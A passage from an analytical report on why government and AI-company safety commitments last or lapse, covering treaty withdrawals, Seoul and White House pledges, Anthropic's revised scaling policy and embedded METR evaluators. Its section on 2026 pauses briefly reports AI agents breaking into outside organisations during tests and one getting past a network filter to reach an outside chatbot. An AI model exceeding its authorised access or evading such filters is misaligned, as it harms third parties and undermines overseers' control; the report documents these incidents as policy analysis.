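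Officials may never need to threaten anyone. The agency could hold a new competition and score a rival slightly higher because the rival's model had completed the government's tests. The losing developer could challenge the published scoring, but it might be unable to examine the classified benchmark behind it. The developer would probably lose, and other suppliers would have good reason to accept the tests next time.

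## What makes a government's commitment last

Officials can press a company for a promise only while they hold office, and their own promises may not last after they leave. A commitment formally remains in force until it expires or someone ends it by the proper procedure, but the parties may stop doing what they promised before then or continue afterward.

In June 1979, Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons. The Senate never voted on it, so it never came into force. Both governments still kept broadly within its main numerical limits until 1986, when Ronald Reagan abandoned them. Even if ratified, the treaty would have expired by then. By contrast, the United States formally remained in the 2015 Paris climate agreement for more than three years after Trump announced in June 2017 that it would leave, while his administration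 dismantled the policies meant to meet the US target.

### Why governments keep their promises

The law can delay or forbid withdrawal from a commitment. Most international agreements have a withdrawal clause, usually requiring some months' notice, which a US president can use regardless of how the country joined. Congress can try to prevent withdrawal, as it did in December 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without an Act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. No court has tested that ban, but *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) quotes an argument that such a law would make a president's power to leave much less certain and judges more likely to hear the case. Executive orders and non-binding instruments usually have no such protection.

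Abandoning a commitment can also hurt a government politically, especially if the people who benefit from the commitment know it and are organised. In April 2017 Trump came close to withdrawing from NAFTA, but backed away after his agriculture secretary showed him a map of the farming areas that would suffer. A safety commitment on AI seldom has such defenders, because people do not know when it has spared them an accident.

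Reciprocity protects a promise if each side values what the other is doing and would lose it by cheating. This depends on verification, since neither side can respond to a breach it has not noticed. Inspectors can count the machines that enrich uranium, but outsiders would find it much harder to check whether a human took part in a decision to attack, because the same drone can operate with or without human approval and a software update can change the procedure overnight. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is therefore reciprocal on paper, but neither government could verify much of the other's compliance.

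Governments build organisations around some promises. Once an office has staff, a budget and regular meetings with its foreign counterparts, a new leader has to make an effort to stop the work, and may find the office useful for other purposes.

### A simple condition for keeping a promise

Some of these mechanisms fit into a short calculation. A party does better by keeping its promise as long as

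one-off gain from breaking it < chance of detection × discounted benefits lost.

A party that breaks a commitment loses the benefits it would have received from continued cooperation, starting next year. Because people care less about later benefits, and may not be around to enjoy them, each year's benefit counts for less than the one before. The discount factor is the value today of one unit of benefit that arrives in a year. If the yearly benefit is *b* and the discount factor is *d*, all future benefits together are worth *bd* + *bd*² + *bd*³ + … = *bd*/(1 − *d*) today.

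In a hypothetical agreement, a government gains 10 a year from keeping its commitment and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its future benefits are worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, or 90 in total. If a detected breach would end those benefits, and the other side has an even chance of detecting one, the expected loss from a breach is 45.

| Discount factor | Chance of detection | Expected loss from breaking the promise |
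|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 81 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | About 12 |
| 0.7 | 1 | About 23 |

If breaking the promise would bring a one-off gain of 30, a party with a discount factor of 0.9 should keep the promise even though it might escape detection, while a party with a discount factor of 0.7 should break it even if the other side is certain to find out. Better verification is therefore of limited use with a leader who cares mainly about the next year or two. A leader can have a low discount factor without being unusually impatient, because they may lose office. One who discounts next year's benefits by a tenth and has a 78 per cent chance of still being in office has a combined factor of about 0.7.

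The calculation assumes that the other side responds to a breach by ending cooperation for good, but governments often don't. It also leaves out political damage at home, which would add to the loss. More importantly for the cases below, it mainly covers secret cheating. Inspectors cannot deter a government that announces its departure, because it has already made detection certain. Its decision then depends on how much it values the benefits of cooperation. If a new president puts the yearly benefit at 2 where the last one put it at 10, the total loss from leaving is only 18, even with a discount factor of 0.9, so a gain of 30 would justify leaving.

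### Nyarko's study of how long agreements survive

A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which is hard to win, so a president might expect something in return for it. Hathaway (2008) argued that congressional-executive agreements are more reliable than treaties, partly because a president would probably find it harder to withdraw from one without Congress. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* examined how long agreements had lasted, using 7,966 that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012.

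His method, survival analysis, comes from medicine, where researchers use it to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. He counted an agreement as alive while it appeared in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list, and as dead once it dropped out. The method also uses data from agreements that were still alive when the study ended, even though their full lifespans are not yet known. It gives the probability that an agreement survives for each length of time. If 90 out of 100 agreements are still in force after ten years, the ten-year survival probability is 0.9.

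Nyarko found that treaties were more likely to survive than comparable executive agreements, even after he accounted for the president who signed the agreement, its subject, the partner country and how divided the parties in Washington were. Cohen (2019) points out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, "Giving the Treaty a Purpose"* that executive agreements Congress approved after negotiations, such as NAFTA, may last about as long as treaties. Those that rest on a general authority Congress gave in advance tend to end sooner. Congress has approved very few agreements after negotiations, so this evidence is weak, but it suggests that a vote on the actual text may matter more than the size of the majority.

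To explain why treaties last longer than executive agreements, Nyarko proposes that presidents use treaties to signal that a promise is serious. Winning over two-thirds of the Senate takes time and favours, so a president who did not expect the promise to last would be less willing to try. In an earlier draft, Nyarko attributed the longer lives of treaties to the political effort they require, but in the published article Nyarko is more cautious about what causes the difference.

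The study compares treaties with congressional-executive agreements and does not measure how long unratified commitments last. The State Department's list does not identify which agreements presidents made on their own authority, so the data include some sole executive agreements but give no separate survival rate for them. The data do not include non-binding instruments. The results therefore cannot be used to estimate how long the US–China understandings will last, nor do they apply to the Accord, which is not an agreement between governments.

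### What duration does and does not measure

An agreement can also end because it has done its job. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out the most important influence on an agreement's lifespan, how long the parties meant it to last. For example, START I, a US–Soviet treaty on nuclear arms, expired in December 2009 at the end of its 15-year term, and the United States and Russia signed a replacement four months later. In the data this looks like a failure to last, although the two countries had kept cooperating.

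Koremenos cites the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A permanent agreement would have been very hard to reach, so governments agreed to a temporary one and changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent over that period. In her random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 involved the United States. Among these, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain conditions and to have a fixed end date. She suggests that this may help explain why governments use executive agreements. Some treaties, by contrast, may last because they require so little of their members.

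In *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, Swaine doubts that an agreement's long life shows reliability. The State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, the other country may have withdrawn, or both may have replaced it with something better. The list also includes "zombie pacts", his term for agreements that nobody has used for years. He adds that the Senate sometimes insists on a treaty, so an agreement's form may be weak evidence of how committed the president was.

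These objections do not overturn Nyarko's finding that treaties remain formally in force longer, but they make it much less clear that a partner should trust a treaty more. Koremenos's point is particularly important for AI, where a sensible limit on computing power might be out of date in three years. Two governments that renewed a modest agreement every two years would have a more durable arrangement than two that signed a permanent one and ignored it.

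Taylor (2019) thinks politics decides which form an international agreement takes. She worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee during the years she covers in *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*. In 2012 a treaty on the rights of disabled people won 61 votes to 38, five short of two-thirds of the senators voting, after homeschooling activists campaigned against it. Her committee later got 17 narrow treaties through, on matters such as extradition and fishing, partly by keeping outside groups from noticing them. The odd result, she writes, is that obscure subjects get treaties while major ones get less durable promises. Even if a treaty on AI would last longer, a president may not have the votes for one.

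### Three reversals

Trump reversed two of Barack Obama's international commitments and revoked Biden's main order on AI. He left the Paris Agreement twice, so the table has four rows.

| Commitment | Form | What leaving required | From announcement to legal exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Non-binding, in the US view | A presidential decision | Same day, 8 May 2018 |
| Paris Agreement, first exit | Executive agreement with non-binding emissions targets | Three years of membership, then a year's notice | 1 June 2017 to 4 November 2020 |
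| Paris Agreement, second exit | The same | A year's notice | 20 January 2025 to 27 January 2026 |
| Biden's AI order, October 2023 | Executive order | Another executive order | Same day, 20 January 2025 |

#### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent (weapons typically need about 90) and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms. Over the next six months it shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. International inspectors confirmed these steps in January 2016, and the United States and its partners lifted the sanctions they had promised to lift.

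The Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that the Obama and Trump administrations both treated the unsigned Iran nuclear deal as a non-binding political commitment. Congress had passed a statute to review the deal but never approved it, and 47 Republican senators had told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Congress had not repealed its sanctions either, so whoever was president had to keep waiving them every few months to sustain the deal. In January 2018 Trump renewed the waivers for what he said was the last time, and in May he withdrew the United States from the deal.

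Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were still finding that Iran was within the deal's main limits. He was objecting to its terms, including the expiry dates on some limits and the lack of limits on missiles, rather than responding to detected cheating. The United States reimposed its sanctions in August and November 2018.

After the United States left the nuclear deal, Iran stayed largely within the deal's limits for about a year. European governments tried to keep trade with Iran going, but most large European companies pulled out because they had more to lose in America. From mid-2019 Iran broke the limits in stages, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. When Biden tried to revive the deal, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden had no power to give. UN sanctions also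 returned in September 2025, at the request of Britain, France and Germany.

The weak legal form of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal was not the only reason it didn't last. Taylor recalls that sending it to the Senate as a treaty would have guaranteed its defeat, so the realistic alternative was probably no deal. But Obama had asked Iran to take steps that were hard to undo in exchange for sanctions waivers that the next president could stop signing.

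#### The Paris Agreement

American negotiators also designed the Paris Agreement to avoid the Senate. Taylor writes that they left out significant binding duties that would arguably have needed Senate approval. Obama joined in 2016. Trump announced the first exit on 1 June 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President Trump's Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement Raises Legal Questions* (2017). The agreement's exit clause delayed that exit until the day after the 2020 election. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program dates the return to 19 February 2021, less than four months after the exit, with a promise to cut emissions by 50 to 52 per cent by 2030.

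The clause gave much less protection the second time. It bars a country from giving notice during its first three years as a member, as quoted in the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025), and that period had passed. Trump had to wait only a year, and his administration did not cooperate in the meantime. News' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026) reports that the United States missed the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) reports that the State Department closed its climate office and that the Environmental Protection Agency withheld emissions data from the UN for the first time. The notice period kept the United States in the agreement for that year, but officials had already removed the people and information that would have given its membership some effect.

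The agreement has survived the loss of its second-largest emitter because most other countries stayed in it, but the loss has still done harm. Associated Press' *US is a big reason for the world losing ground in fight* (2026) describes a UN report in October that projected more warming than had been forecast a year earlier and named the United States as a major cause.

Ratification might not have kept the United States in the Paris Agreement. The Senate approved the older treaty behind it, the UN climate convention, in 1992, as the libertarian magazine Reason notes, but Trump gave notice to leave that too. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives 27 February 2027 as the date the withdrawal takes effect. The United States had stayed in the convention for more than three decades before the notice, though the convention demanded far less than the Iran deal did. Ratification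 could make an exit harder to reverse. Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement without seeking anyone's approval, whereas lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention without another two-thirds Senate vote.

#### Biden's order on AI

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, Biden assigned federal agencies more than 100 tasks. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would make routine the order's reporting requirement for large training runs, but did not finish it before Biden left office. A finished regulation would have been harder to remove than the order, because an agency must normally publish a proposal and consider comments before repealing a regulation.

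Three days after revoking the order, Trump told officials to find everything agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or cancel whatever conflicted with his own policy. Some of that work survived. Under Biden, the Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its emphasis, but it kept testing models by agreement with developers. New guidance in April 2025 also kept Biden's requirement that each agency have a senior AI official.

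The order was therefore the easiest of these commitments to end, but some of the work done under it has lasted. The institute's staff had scarce skills that were still useful to a government that cared more about competition with China than about Biden's idea of safety. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order for voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release.

Each of these reversals began when a president from the other party valued the promise less than his predecessor had, not when someone discovered secret cheating. In the case of Paris, Biden then valued it more. Inspectors could not have prevented this, and a notice period only delayed it.

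### An unratified agreement that has lasted

Famous reversals give a misleading picture of how long executive agreements last, because agreements that officials keep attract little attention. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed one another, and an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. In 1972 John Warner, the US navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow. It required ships to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks. The Senate did not vote on it, and either side could leave with six months' notice.

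The agreement outlasted the Soviet Union and was still in force between the United States and Russia half a century after it was signed. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, but neither government withdrew from the agreement.

The condition set out earlier helps explain why the agreement lasted. A captain gained very little from another dangerous manoeuvre, the victim was almost certain to notice it, and both navies benefited every year from fewer collisions. Officers from the two navies met annually to review incidents, so they could complain about a breach without ending the agreement. Few voters cared about the subject, so no presidential candidate had much reason to promise to withdraw.

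The US–China channel for AI incidents has some of the same advantages. It requires little of either government, both could benefit from it, and each can tell whether the other answers. But China has suspended similar arrangements to show displeasure. In August 2022 it cancelled regular talks on safety at sea after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. A limit on training or on military AI would be much harder to keep than either, because a government might gain a great deal by breaking it and have a fair chance of not being caught. The lasting agreement at sea shows that a promise can last without ratification, though it was also unusually easy to keep.

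### The case for letting successors leave

If a president makes a promise without asking the legislature, there is a good argument that the next president should be able to drop it. Durability may therefore be undesirable in such cases, although this section has so far treated it as something to want.

Elections would decide much less if each president could settle policy for later ones. Even legislatures generally cannot do this with ordinary laws, since a later legislature can repeal them. It would be strange if a president acting alone could bind future governments more firmly than Congress can. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The President, Congress, and Shared Authority over International Accords* (2017) includes a warning that the US founders saw danger in giving the president too much power to make or leave binding agreements. A president who wants to commit the country for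 20 years can ask for a vote, and a partner who deals with a president alone can see that there has been no vote.

Because unratified promises are easier to abandon, presidents who want theirs to last have a reason to seek the Senate's consent. Easy exit also lets later governments correct mistakes, and AI policy is especially likely to need correction. A government that took office in 2029 might find that a limit from 2026 was blocking harmless medical research or covered the wrong systems.

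Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, takes the opposite view in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*. He argues that Congress should take part in any decision to leave even the Paris Agreement or the Iran deal. On Paris, he reasons that Congress knew about and supported American climate diplomacy, and so implicitly authorised presidents to make such agreements but not to withdraw from them. But if legislators' failure to object is enough to let one president join an agreement, it is hard to see why it should not also let the next one leave it.

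The better objection to a successor's withdrawal is that others have relied on the promise. Iran could not easily get its reactor back, and a company might spend heavily to meet a standard that a new president abolishes. These losses do not make an unapproved promise permanent, but they are a reason to withdraw openly, with notice and time to adjust. If the promise is binding under international law, the successor must also follow its exit terms or accept that the country is in breach, whether or not Congress approved it.

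The argument from elections also has a limit, because it protects later voters' freedom to choose and some choices cannot be undone. If a president dropped a rule on human control of weapons and an AI system then started a war, voters at the next election could restore the rule but not undo the war. A successor's right to leave a commitment is therefore weakest where leaving could do lasting damage before the next election. It is strong for most other promises, including a reporting rule or a dialogue with China, which a later government could restart.

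## Whether AI companies have kept their commitments

When Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, he left in place the promises that companies had made to Biden's White House in 2023. The companies had said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues, according to the copy in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. Congress has passed no such law for frontier models, so the commitments still stand on paper, though the 2023 text does not specify whether the newer state laws count. The first thorough attempt to assess whether the companies have acted on them appeared only in 2025.

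### The 2023 commitments to the White House

Fifteen companies signed the White House commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the 2023 text. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: whether a company stored the weights securely, gave access only to staff who needed it, and ran a programme to detect insider threats.

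A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers used material up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. It is hard to say, for example, what a company must do to "protect children".

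The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Fourteen companies got full marks, many because they made no audio or image models |
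| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find flaws) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
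| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it had helped citizens understand the technology |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues report the last figure as 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their detailed results, because they give Palantir, a data analysis company, zero in one calculation and full marks in the other. This discrepancy changes the overall average by less than one point.

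The points for labelling matter more. A company that makes no images received full marks for the promise to label them, although it has not kept that promise in any useful sense. Without the four labelling indicators, the average across all companies falls from 53 to about 47 per cent.

#### Hidden compliance and what companies would have done anyway

A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence of action, not that the company did nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. But public documents showed that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much danger.

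The scores could also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection. A company that published a good policy and then ignored it would also have scored well.

The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the promise. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but companies that sell models have a commercial reason to do that anyway. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. Measuring the promise's effect would require comparing the signatories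 with similar companies that never signed, or with their own conduct before July 2023.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend fitting each commitment to the company making it, since a promise to protect model weights means little from a company that trains no models. Finally, they recommend public verification, for instance through a report six months after signing. The Accord does badly on all three, and its requests are the same for a chipmaker as for a model developer.

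### The 2024 Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are easier to assess because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by a known date. The framework would explain which severe risks the company would test for, what level of risk it would find intolerable, and what it would do if the risk reached that level. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) sets the deadline as the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

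Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at first, and four joined later. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names those that had not.

| Group | Published a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu; IBM only summarised existing practices, and Samsung covered only AI on its devices |
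| Later four | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, Minimax |

Sixty per cent of signatories kept the plainest promise in the document. Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax, which did not, are Chinese, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the failure was not specific to China. The number of companies keeping the promise did not grow after the deadline, as METR had already counted twelve in its March 2025 edition. One of the twelve, xAI, had only a draft by the deadline and finished its framework that August.

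The dates when companies published their frameworks are better evidence that the promise changed behaviour than anything in the White House scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before or around the time of the Seoul summit, so they may have needed no prompting. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, and they probably would not all have done so then without the promise.

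#### What the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

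The companies scored low against a demanding standard, and they had never promised to match nuclear power stations. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a group that promotes AI risk management, and took their benchmark from an earlier proposal that shares an author with the study. The study measures what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

Some findings by Stelling and colleagues nonetheless bear directly on the Seoul promise that it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed its own risk thresholds. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable test. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, which would make it hard for an outsider to show that a company had broken its promise.

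Several of the twelve companies therefore met the deadline with a document that committed them to little. Some companies also weakened their frameworks when they revised them, often without a clear explanation.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind. The policy used AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. Anthropic pledged that if its safeguards did not keep up with its models, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this general pledge, its biggest revision, and explained the change at length.

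Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. By then its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models arrived before the results. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible", and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

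Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises to delay only in certain circumstances.

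| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads in developing a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

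"Highly capable" here originally meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The conditions are hard to satisfy. In the second row, a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from the duty to delay.

#### Whether this broke a promise

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that seemed reasonable to itself. He added that it had already changed requirements when they became inconvenient. Anthropic's own record of changes gives this some support. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third level of security had to withstand, and it activated that level the same month.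 Anthropic's reason was that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risks in question.

In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On this view, people who thought Anthropic could not change its commitments had misread the policy.

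Anthropic did not secretly break its word. By its own account, it had never reached the point of having to pause, and it announced the change to its commitment, so the FTC would have little basis for calling its conduct deceptive. But a promise to pause is meant to hold even when pausing would hurt the company. A company that withdraws such a promise because rivals are catching up has kept it only while doing so required little sacrifice.

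The Seoul commitments make the change harder to defend. They let companies change their approach if they explain why, which Anthropic did. But the pledge to hold back a model whose risks stay above a company's thresholds makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could answer that each company sets its own thresholds and may base them on how much its model adds to risks that others have already created. If every signatory did this, however, the least careful company would in effect set the limit for everyone.

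Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. Since April 2026 the company has stated that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request outside reviews. But in February Anthropic promised to show its full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and the July version guarantees this only for a group of at least 200 employees, while the rest see a lightly edited copy.

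### A similar exception at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety policy began to allow for competitors' conduct ten months before Anthropic's did. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, barred the company from deploying a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

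Before using this exception, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly admit the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions narrow the exception, and an outsider could at least check whether OpenAI had made an announcement. But a company that only has to stay slightly ahead of the least careful developer can still lower its standards as that developer does. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk against their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

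### Outside evaluators inside the companies

PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) reported that the 2023 commitments called for outside oversight of some AI systems but did not specify who would audit the technology. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an answer in a plan for slowing down, whose first step was to have evaluators work inside the laboratories. Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

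Anthropic began carrying out its commitment within five weeks. On 15 October it announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools, roughly matching what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or some details of how the models are built.

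Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. This goes well beyond Anthropic's policy, which requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. Most evaluators have less freedom. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish.

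Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of rotating examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, because reading the internal reports alone would take up most of their time. Another difference is that a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's agreement.

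Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* also questions how independent people can be while working in Anthropic's offices under binding agreements. METR has separated the team from its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, and Anthropic requires evaluators to have no financial stake in the company. These precautions are sensible, but a better test of the team's independence will come when METR wants to publish something that embarrasses Anthropic.

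OpenAI had made less visible progress. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, still described OpenAI's version as a promise.

### The pauses of 2026

Several events of 2026 suggest that AI companies sometimes hold back even when they have a lot to lose by it, though the rest of the record might suggest otherwise. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had admitted that its models breached three organisations during faulty tests, disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)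 that it had paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. It said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

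No known law required OpenAI or Anthropic to make these decisions. The Seoul commitments describe a company declining to deploy a model whose risks it cannot control. OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra is close to that, although OpenAI did not publicly present it as keeping the promise. These decisions weaken Anthropic's argument about competitors, at least over short periods, because OpenAI delayed valuable work with no agreement that others would do the same, and Anthropic paused some training six months after giving up its general pledge to pause.

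But the pauses came after embarrassing incidents, when regulators were already investigating, so carrying on would also have hurt the companies. A model that attacks outside computers also exposes its developer to lawsuits and drives away customers. The companies chose how much to stop and when to resume, and most of the pauses with a known end lasted weeks. The pauses show that a developer will sometimes hold back after something has gone wrong, but the old pledge required it to stop beforehand and not resume until its safeguards were adequate.

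### What goes with keeping a promise

Setting some of these promises side by side suggests which features matter.

| Promise | Precision | Cost of keeping it | Who can check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report models' capabilities (2023) | Fair | Low | Anyone | All 16 companies did |
| Protect model weights (2023) | Low | High | Mostly insiders | At least ten of 16 published no evidence |
| Publish a safety framework (2024) | High on the date, low on content | Low | Anyone | Twelve of 20 had done so by December 2025 |
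| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic, 2023) | Low, because thresholds proved ambiguous | Very high | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic withdrew it in 2026 |
| Embed outside evaluators (Anthropic, 2026) | Fair | Modest | Anyone can see whether they arrive | Began within five weeks |
| Embed outside evaluators (OpenAI, 2026) | Fair | Modest | Anyone can see whether they arrive | Still a promise in mid-October |

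Companies seem more likely to keep the parts of a promise that are precise. They published a burst of documents in response to the Paris deadline, but their definitions of intolerable risk were vague because the commitment to define it was less precise. Even a clear deadline is not enough by itself, since eight companies missed one.

The best predictor of whether a company keeps a commitment seems to be how much keeping it would hurt its business. Companies were most consistent in doing what they already had a commercial reason to do, and the promise Anthropic withdrew was the one that could have lost it its place in the market. In its October filing to sell shares, Anthropic makes the same distinction between accepting evaluators and slowing down. This fits the condition set out earlier for keeping a promise.

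Competitors' conduct matters largely because it makes commitments harder to keep. In July 2026 people working at leading AI companies signed a letter in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option to slow down later with a third party's support.

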